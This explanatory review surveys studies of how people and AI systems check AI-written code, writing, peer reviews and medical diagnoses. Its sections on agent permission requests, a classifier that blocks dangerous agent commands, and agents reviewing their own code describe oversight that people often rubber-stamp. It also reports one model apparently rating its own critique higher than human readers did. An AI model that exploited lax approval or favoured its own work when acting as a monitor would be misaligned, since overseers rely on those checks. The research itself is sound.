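| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

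Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, even though the share with human comments fell. The number without any human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comments doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing, but reviewers seem to have had the same amount of careful attention for a growing amount of code.

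AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand code that nobody on the team had written, or the changes may have waited in a longer queue. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and about 73 hours in 2026, after a peak of 114. The company kept up its pace by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the study it began to let AI approve some of them automatically.

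Results from open-source projects are less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical gap between these and pull requests with traces of AI was 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with no ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although outsiders presumably know the code less well.

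### What reverts measure

He and his colleagues looked for signs of broken code and found that the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly despite there being so much less human commentary. They also checked whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon after merging them. A developer was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than of another change, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. So these developers were busier, with no sign that they spent a larger share of their time on repairs.

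Rapid growth slightly lowers the share of pull requests that are reverts, because a revert comes after the change it undoes, and by then the total has grown. If 2% of changes are undone a month later and the total grows by 10% a month, roughly the rate at this company, reverts make up 1.8% of pull requests. A large rise in obvious failures would still have been visible.

Less obvious failures might not show up in reverts. A team reverts a change when it causes trouble soon, someone traces the trouble to that change, and undoing it is easier than patching it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does working code that the next developer can't follow. Yang, He and Zhou cite older studies in which about 75% of review comments concerned things like readability, naming and structure, and the rest concerned functional defects. If that was also true at this company,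 most of the criticism it lost when human comments became fewer was of a kind that reverts don't measure.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that slower damage remains possible. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, more than the 2.1-fold growth in features. Without records of which bugs were fixed, they can't tell whether developers were clearing an old backlog or repairing new AI-written code.

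### More code, somewhat more software

Human review is one of several steps that limit how much AI-written code reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. They measured output at successive stages, from *commits* (saved sets of edits) to *releases* (packaged versions of a program). With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases were:

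| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. Economists describe this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs only work in fixed proportions and large when one can easily stand in for the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, that gives:

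output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. These figures use equal weights for illustration, but the ceiling exists with any weights, and the only way past it is to do more of the human work or automate that too.

The data don't isolate review from the other human work, such as deciding what to build and preparing a launch. A release also counts only once, even if it contains more changes than releases used to. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people haven't found them yet.

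### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent may also ask for permission before it runs a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task.

An approval rate of 97% could be sensible, because most commands are harmless. By the break-even rule for checking, people have little reason to read each command unless a rare mistake would do serious harm. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants something different. Still, it's plausible that people engage more with plans than with commands, because they know what they want built, while judging a command takes technical knowledge and the requests arrive dozens of times a day.

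Anthropic's seeded test is more informative. A research firm hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier, which can approve or block commands in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

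| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases, but it fits the earlier evidence that people and AI tend to miss the same things.

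Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and its post omits how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the test. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. People protecting their own work might read requests more carefully, but they would also see far more of them over a year than anyone did in the study.

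### AI checking AI-written code

The classifier is an example of one AI checking another, with a person overseeing both. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested an early version of this arrangement for code. They trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. For training and test material, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors had to check that an AI critic would miss each bug at least some of the time, so these were hard cases.

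Other contractors then reviewed the Python code. They had a median of five years' experience with the language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Even so, CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software libraries that the code used.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems, though still more than people working without it. The contractors often deleted comments but rarely added any, so they improved the reviews mainly by removing false flags and seldom caught bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

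CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw its criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three in four of its criticisms did not change the rating much.

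Current tools can read a whole repository and run the code, which CriticGPT could not. But the same model often writes the code and reviews it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI was the first to review AI-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. OpenAI's agent, Codex, uses the same underlying model to write and review code. It comments on 36% of the pull requests it wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

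Trębacz and colleagues take the similar percentages as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by its own model. But they found that it caught a smaller share of known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code. The model might have the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing, or the bugs left in Codex's code might be harder to find. The test results fit either explanation, and the test includes only problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. A reviewer from another developer might reduce any overlap in blind spots.

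### Instruction files for agents

Some of the least examined changes are to the files that control coding agents. Many repositories now have *agent instruction files*, which contain instructions in ordinary English about which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. A wrong sentence in one of these files can affect everything the agent does afterwards, yet no compiler will reject it and few projects have a test that would detect it.

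Yang, He and Zhou studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files. About a third showed explicit signs of AI authorship. In 72% of the pull requests, no reviewer, human or AI, raised a real concern about the instructions. Most of these changes were part of a larger pull request, and reviewers often discussed the code and ignored the instructions.

Both a person and an AI had reviewed 139 of the pull requests with AI-written instructions. In 109 of them (78%), the AI missed at least one substantive concern that the person raised, so the human review added something in most cases. Yang, He and Zhou do not report how often the person missed something that the AI raised, so the 78% doesn't show that people are better reviewers overall.

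AI and human reviewers also commented on different things. Formatting and structure made up 19% of the AI reviewers' comments and 3% of the human ones. People more often pointed out that something was missing (25% against 5%), and almost only people asked whether a rule should exist at all. One AI reviewer praised a file for its correct folder structure when the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

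This might only reflect how projects had set up their AI reviewers, so Yang, He and Zhou gave three current agents the full repositories and asked them to review 446 of the pull requests. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these pull requests. Each agent raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and the three together raised 6.9%.

These percentages are very low, but they need careful interpretation. The agents got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised, and about a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that never engaged with the instructions. More importantly, the study had no second group of human reviewers. Two experienced developers asked what is missing from a page of instructions might also give quite different answers, so each would recover only a small share of the other's concerns. Still, the misses mattered to the people involved, since authors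 acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed.

On ordinary code, agents do much better. Besides the 71.9% in the bug benchmark, Yang, He and Zhou cite tools that find 20% to 32% of human concerns on one benchmark and 73% to 77% on another. They argue that agents succeed when a comment can be checked against something external, and fail when it depends on a judgement about what the project needs. The benchmarks differ too much to prove this, but it is consistent with the results within the study, where agents did best on outdated facts and broken commands and worst on whether a rule was worth having.

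### Why tests change the comparison

Tests matter so much for AI-written code because they catch some faults even when the reviewer isn't paying attention. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its changes wrong and a reviewer catches 30% of the faulty ones. Then 7% of the AI's changes are faulty and get through, or 10% if the reviewer approves everything unread. If tests first catch 70% of the faulty changes, these figures fall to 2.1% and 3%, so an inattentive reviewer adds 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.

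The true difference is probably smaller still, since tests tend to catch the more obvious faults and leave the harder ones to the reviewer. But a test catches the thousandth fault as reliably as the first, and a doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary has no comparable check. Good tests may be one reason reverts at He's company stayed flat while human reviewers commented less, although He and colleagues did not examine this.

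A coding agent can also run the tests itself and correct its work before anyone sees it, which saves the reviewer time. An AI critic can likewise run the code to check whether a suspected bug is real. OpenAI found that a reviewer that could access the whole repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Agents don't yet make full use of the ability to run code. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent ran code in only about 10% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching.

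A test can only check what somebody thought to specify. Suppose a shop wants a discount for customers over 65, and the AI writes code that gives it to everyone 65 or older. If the AI also writes the test, it will probably make the same mistake, and the test will pass. A second AI that sees only the code and the test will find that they agree. A reviewer who knows the shop's policy could spot the error in seconds, but only by reading the pull request.

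He and colleagues therefore recommend that companies plan review capacity as deliberately as they plan output. They suggest deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review, setting targets for how thoroughly people review the rest, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. A change to a button's colour that passes its tests might reasonably go in without human review. It is much more important for a person to review changes to who gets a discount or to the instructions an agent will follow.

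## AI feedback and AI drafts in writing and peer review

Most writing has no equivalent of the tests used to check code. An advertisement or a story can be good in many ways, so researchers who compare AI's roles in writing have rarely counted errors. They usually measure quality, through ratings or clicks, and writers' feelings, such as whether they think of the text as their own, so a text can do well on both measures and still contain a false statement.

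### Ghostwriters and sounding boards

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and nonexperts write advertising copy with and without a language model. Some used the model as a "ghostwriter", which wrote the copy for them, and others used it as a "sounding board", which commented on their own copy. These roles are close to AI as author and AI as critic. Chen and Chan measured quality by how often social media users clicked on the ads.

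Using the model as a sounding board improved nonexperts' ads. Using it as a ghostwriter could make experts' ads worse, which Chen and Chan attribute to anchoring on the model's copy. A draft can hurt experts more because it replaces something better they would have written. Clicks are a more realistic test than the opinions of a few raters, but they can't reveal errors, and an ad that exaggerates what a product does might well get more clicks.

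*Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024) found that people also wrote less creative poems when they edited an AI's draft than when they wrote alone. In a second study, this deficit disappeared when people wrote the poem with the AI. Experts' creativity ratings averaged 14.70 for the co-creators and 12.53 for the editors, according to *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, which summarises the study. The co-creators also had more confidence in their creative ability, and McGuire and colleagues think this explains part of the difference. Because the AI helped write the poems and didn't act as a critic, the two studies support writing some of the text oneself but don't show that the AI should only comment.

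In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*, de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that only commented on people's work during creative tasks. The feedback made their work more original in both verbal and visual tasks, partly by changing how they judged their own originality.

### Contributing ideas or only approving them

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, compared three ways of working with an AI author. In their experiment, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next. Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned them to three groups for the second day:

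- The confirmation group let the AI do everything, from the idea to the final edit, and could only accept or reject its output.
- The ideas group came up with the story and outlined it without AI. The AI then wrote and edited the text, which the students could accept or reject.
- The copilot group worked with the AI at every stage.

Four people rated each story on a scale from 1 to 7. The confirmation group's stories scored 0.34 points lower than the ideas group's and 0.32 lower than the copilot group's. They were less interesting and less coherent, though about equally original. The lower scores came mainly from the stronger writers, who could only approve or reject and so had little chance to use their skill. Weaker writers did no better in this group than in the others.

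Students finished their stories about 36% faster on the second day, and the time saved didn't differ significantly between the groups. Thinking of the story themselves therefore didn't measurably slow the ideas group overall. They spent longer on the outline but saved more time on the draft.

In all three groups, the AI wrote at least part of the story, so the experiment can't show whether an AI critic would have been better. It suggests that an AI author works better when a person first decides what the text is about. The confirmation group was an extreme case, since most people who get a draft from an AI are free to rewrite it. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, and a current model might come up with better stories by itself.

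AI drafts have done much better on short, practical texts. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training module on using AI at work, reviews some of this evidence. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals, access to a chatbot cut writing time by 40% and raised graded quality by 18%. Gero and colleagues had 253 people write short essays, either without AI or with its help at different stages, and the essays drafted by AI scored highest. A manager who cares only about the quality of a routine memo may therefore have good reason to start from an AI draft.

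### Ownership of the text

People tend to feel differently about a text when an AI wrote the first draft. In *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, Lee, Yin and Jia (2026) gave 269 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as human resources and management. One group wrote without AI, another copied and pasted an AI's text, and a third wrote a draft and refined it with AI.

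HR Dive reports that pasting AI output lowered people's sense of ownership by 20% compared with writing unaided. It also lowered their confidence in doing the work without AI and their sense that the work was meaningful, by 10% each. People who wrote a draft before using AI felt about the same as those who had no AI.

The people who pasted were the most satisfied of the three groups immediately after the task, but the least satisfied after doing a later task unaided. Someone who chooses a way of working by how it feels at the time could therefore choose the one they will like least later.

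These outcomes are all feelings, and they come from an extreme version of AI as author in which the person checks nothing. Editing an AI's draft probably preserves some sense of ownership, but not all of it. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of both essays and stories when ChatGPT generated the content than when they led the writing themselves. In the study by Gero and colleagues, one group wrote their own outlines and received AI drafts based on them, yet credited the AI with 27% of the ideas as well as 57% of the text.

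Interviews in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing supportive messages on mental health forums, gave similar evidence. Two participants felt they were mostly cleaning up the system's text, and one of them would have preferred to write something for the AI to refine. Another participant had found that writing first worked well. Refining differs from criticising, though, because the AI becomes the author of whatever it rewrites.

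Ownership can affect what people do later. The training module also describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which some people wrote personal goals based on their own reflections, while others retyped goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were of much higher quality, but two weeks later, 73% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with the AI's goals. Differences in ownership accounted for about a third of this effect. A text that commits someone to doing something may therefore work better if they write it themselves, even if they write it less well.

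A weaker sense of ownership might also make people check less. In *Delegated Minds* (2026), an experiment with 138 people, those who wrote with an AI assistant felt less in control and less invested in the text, and knew it less well. Brookings, a US research institute, describes research in which people put in less effort when they thought AI had done the creative part of a task. Neither result shows how many errors people missed, but a writer who barely knows what a report says will find it hard to notice mistakes in it.

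### Fewer edits to AI drafts

Researchers can observe some of this checking by counting people's edits. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial around an imaginary scientific conference. Participants with relevant expertise edited an abstract (the short summary at the start of a paper) for submission. Either a person or an AI had written it, and only some participants knew which. Other experts then voted to accept or reject the edited abstracts without knowing their source.

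When participants didn't know the source, they edited the AI's abstracts less than the human ones. They probably saw less to fix, since Hazra and colleagues found that participants often considered the AI's abstracts more readable. Trust in AI can't explain the difference, because nobody had told them that an AI was involved.

The gap closed when participants knew the source, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less. They edited the AI abstracts about as much whether or not they knew an AI had written them. Labeling a text as AI-written may therefore do little to make people check it more closely.

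Fewer edits to AI drafts could mean that the drafts were better or that people checked them less well. Suppose a human draft has ten faults and an editor fixes six. If an AI draft has five faults and the editor fixes three, the editor is just as careful and two faults remain. If the AI draft also has ten faults and the editor fixes three, seven remain. The editor makes three changes to the AI draft either way, so we can't tell the two cases apart by counting edits.

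The votes favour the first explanation, since reviewers accepted the AI's abstracts about as often as the human ones. But careful changes of style improved an AI abstract's chance of acceptance when its editor knew the source, so at least some of the AI's drafts could have been better. The votes are also weak evidence about accuracy, because an editor and a reviewer could both miss an overstated result in a smoothly written abstract. Planting errors in the abstracts would show how often this happens, but Hazra and colleagues measured edits and acceptance instead.

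Many edits don't prove that someone checked the content either. In the study by Gero and colleagues, people changed an AI's draft more than others changed their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. In an experiment by Baumler and colleagues, 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, to sound like themselves. The results remained much closer to the AI's style than to the participants' own, but participants thought they sounded as much like them as their unaided writing did. If people can't tell how much of an AI's style remains in their text, they may also overestimate how thoroughly they have checked its claims.

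### Stories that resemble each other

When many people start from drafts by the same model, their texts can become more alike. Hosanagar and Ahn used software to measure how similar the stories in each group were:

| | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation group | 0.779 | 0.592 |
| Copilot group | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| Ideas group | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Without AI | 0.647 | 0.532 |

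Stories became more alike in every group that used AI, but least in the ideas group. Genres became more alike only in the confirmation group, where students had no part in choosing the genre. Many students wrote young adult fiction on the first day, but with AI, more of them wrote fantasy, crime and science fiction.

An individual student wouldn't notice the similarity between the stories, which shows only when someone reads many of them together. The AI led many students away from their own experience and towards genres they might not have tried, so each story could seem more adventurous than the writer's last one.

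Opinions can converge in the same way. Hazra and colleagues cite research in which biased AI models influenced users' views as well as their writing. This would do little harm in a thank-you note, but it matters much more when an organisation asks several people for their opinions because it wants them to notice different things, as in peer review.

### Drafted feedback on student essays

Feedback on someone else's work is itself a piece of writing, so an AI can either draft it or comment on it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) tested drafting in a large undergraduate course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. A system called FeedbackWriter suggested feedback on the students' essays, and the assistants could adopt, edit or ignore each suggestion. (The AI criticises the student's essay here, but it is the author of the feedback that the assistant checks.)

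Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than those whose feedback came from an assistant alone. The feedback was also easier to act on and did more to encourage independent learning. Better revisions are stronger evidence than ratings of the feedback would be, because they show that it helped students. They don't show how often an assistant passed on a wrong criticism, and with only 11 assistants, the results could depend a lot on which assistants took part.

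The researchers partly credit the course's detailed marking guides, which the instructors had refined over several rounds. A guide lists what a good essay must contain, so an assistant can check a suggestion against the essay one item at a time. People still have to apply such a standard, though. The Greek teachers in the Goulas experiment also had a list of the correct answers, and they still left the harsh grades too low.

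### AI comments on human reviews

In peer review, researchers criticise a paper that others have written and recommend whether to publish it. Large AI conferences now receive so many papers that they struggle to find enough good reviewers, and some have begun to use AI.

In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tested AI as a critic of human reviews for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the experiment, in which about half of 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of the selected reviews, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send private comments on vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

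| | With AI comments | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 26.6% | 9.4% |

Reviewers who updated their reviews used about two-thirds of the comments they had received, but most reviewers changed nothing, so only 17.7% of all comments were used. Another AI model judged which comments a reviewer had used. Thakkar and colleagues then chose 100 updated reviews from those that used most of their comments. Two researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. Because of how the reviews were chosen, the 89% doesn't describe the typical review.

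The comments made reviews clearer without much effect on the reviewers' judgements. Average scores changed about as much with the comments as without them. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers for which the system could comment on at least one review, and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. We would expect this from the system's design. It didn't suggest new criticisms, and it rarely claimed that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, because it had to quote a passage that proved the misunderstanding. Nearly all of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific.

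When the system pointed out an oversight, the reviewer still had to decide what to do. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The AI critic therefore wrote part of the second review, and both cases count as successes in the experiment.

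### AI reviews for a whole conference

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had AI write full reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of the 22,977 papers in the main part of the conference received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The system reviewed all the papers in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Its reviews contained no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions.

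The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences in each direction were:

| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points not previously considered | 0.61 better |
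| Suggesting better presentation | 0.54 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |

The survey asked for opinions about errors and did not count the errors themselves. It was also voluntary. Authors were more favourable to the AI than reviewers were, perhaps because the AI's reviews couldn't recommend rejection.

Reviewers and senior members thought the AI could supplement people but not replace them. Among them, 47% agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI had changed their view of the paper. That share may be reasonable if the human reviewers were usually right, but Biswas and colleagues cannot tell whether those who changed their minds were right to.

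### How much another AI reviewer adds

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. On a measure combining all three, the best AI reviewer scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Part of the AI's advantage may come from leaving out its weaker criticisms, because AI reviewers could raise at most five, while human reviewers raised about nine on average.

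An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer raised, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. The study of agent instruction files lacked this comparison, which shows that a low share of matching points isn't by itself a sign of a poor AI reviewer. About a quarter of the AI's points were ones no human reviewer had made.

On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that a panel of AI reviewers would probably offer fewer perspectives than a panel of people.

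Tests with planted errors show the same problem. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as false claims and bad reasoning in papers from eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of them. Six models, each running in the same review software, together caught 83.3%. Given their individual catch rates, they would have caught more than 99% together if their misses had been independent. Adding models helps, but they miss many of the same errors.

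Some AI reviews reach authors without a label. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. Detection software classed 21% as fully AI-generated, and these resembled each other slightly more than the other reviews did. The difference was much larger for AI reviews that the researchers generated themselves for 60 papers. A question about how "the method" handled something appeared in 22% of one model's reviews, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

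Baumann and colleagues also found that human reviewers' scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI reviewers' scores did. This isn't strong evidence that the human scores were more accurate, since the people who make the decisions read those scores first. More worryingly, having a language model rewrite a paper, without adding any new science, raised its AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Good style seems to influence AI reviewers as well as the people who edited Hazra's abstracts.

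### One paper reviewed in both directions

Only one of these studies tried both arrangements on the same paper. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that the person who criticises a paper shouldn't also be the only one to turn that criticism into a score. To see whether this could work, they used just one paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025.

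In one direction, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique of a paper without a score, and four newly recruited researchers read the critique and rated the paper. In the other, ChatGPT read the four original human critiques without their scores, inferred a rating from each, and flagged possible problems in them. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

| Who wrote the critique | Who rated the paper | Ratings |
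|---|---|---|
| Four original reviewers | The same reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| AI | Four new researchers | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| Four original reviewers | AI | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| AI | AI | 8 |

The ratings based on the AI's critique are much closer together than the original ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading the same detailed list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the four researchers near the middle. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they relied on the same critique and did not judge independently.

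But there is a simpler explanation for the lower disagreement. Wang and colleagues picked this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without AI. Similarly, a student picked for an unusually bad exam result will usually do better on the next one. The study covered only one paper and had no group of new reviewers working unaided, so it can't separate the two explanations.

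The AI's rating of 8 for its own critique, in which it found no problems, is also hard to interpret. Four people read the same text and gave the paper 5 or 6, so the model may have favoured its own work. But it also rated the human critiques an average of 1.25 points higher than the reviewers did. It flagged at least one problem in each of those critiques, such as superficial or inaccurate comments, but nobody established which flags were correct.

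All four researchers found it easier to check the AI's critique than to write a normal review. Wang and colleagues calculate that a conference could replace four full reviews with two full reviews and two checks of an AI critique. If a check takes half as long as a review, this saves a quarter of the reviewers' time. However, two of the four researchers never opened the paper, so they could not have noticed a flaw that the AI had left out.

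## Performance and skill when the AI is better than the person

When an AI does a task better than the person who would otherwise do it, asking the person to go first may just produce a worse first version. The argument for AI as author then runs as follows:

1. The AI makes fewer errors than the person.
2. The person can't reliably tell the AI's errors from its correct answers.
3. The person therefore adds errors by doing the work, and often also by editing what the AI has done.

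If all of this is true, a hospital should let the AI make the diagnosis and discourage doctors from changing it. Using the AI as a critic wouldn't avoid the problem, because a doctor who can't tell when the AI is right will also dismiss many of its correct flags.

### Does the AI make fewer errors?

Some of the best evidence that it does comes from simulated diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors. In most earlier tests, models received all the facts about a patient at once. MAI-DxO has to choose which questions to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its possible diagnoses as the results arrive, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

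EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

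An earlier version of the study compared the system only with physicians who had no references. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this took away resources doctors normally rely on, including their colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The new results show they were right about the references, which raised physicians' scores by 14 points, though this closed less than a quarter of the gap.

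The study still didn't include teams of specialists. The journal's cases are unusual, and a general physician would refer many such patients to someone else, so the emergency cases are a fairer comparison. The gap there is 33 points. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap from a different study, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

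An AI can also be better at one part of a job and worse at another. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School found that language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses, which doctors use to decide which tests to order. In Sossavi's mammography experiment, the AI found about as many cancers as the radiologists but raised more false alarms.

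Simulated cases don't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will evaluate the patients independently. If the researchers publish both sets of answers case by case, we could also see how often the AI and the physicians are wrong about the same patients.

### Can people tell when it is wrong?

Even when an AI is much better than a person, the person could still improve the results. At the rates in Microsoft's study, MAI-DxO would get 20 of 100 emergency cases wrong. If physicians' errors were independent of the AI's, a physician working alone would get about nine of those 20 right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right in about 89 cases instead of 80. The possible gain would be smaller if physicians and the AI tended to miss the same cases.

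It is hard to know which cases those are. In the same 100 cases, the AI is right and the physician wrong about 42 times. Compared with always following the AI, physicians who followed their own judgement in every disagreement would gain nine correct diagnoses and lose about 42.

For edits to help on balance here, a physician would have to correct the AI's wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, that ratio would have to exceed 19. An expert whose checking improves one model's answers can therefore make a more accurate successor's answers worse, with no loss of skill.

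People have some ability to tell errors from correct answers. Worledge's law students and the London arbitrators rejected most of the AI's mistakes, but Biro's doctors missed most of the serious ones. People are least able to tell when checking takes a long time or requires knowledge they lack.

Now suppose MAI-DxO is the critic, so the physicians diagnose the 100 emergency cases first and it objects whenever it disagrees. The physicians start with 47 correct diagnoses. The AI correctly objects to about 42 of their 53 errors and wrongly objects to about nine of their correct diagnoses. If they accept 80% of the correct objections and 30% of the wrong ones, they finish with 78 correct diagnoses, slightly fewer than the AI gets alone. If they accept only half of the correct objections, they finish with 65. When the AI is this much better than the physicians, it does as well as a critic as it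 does as an author only if they accept nearly all of its correct objections.

### Do people make the AI's work worse?

An early trial with language models made this worry well known. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians were given up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, along with their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

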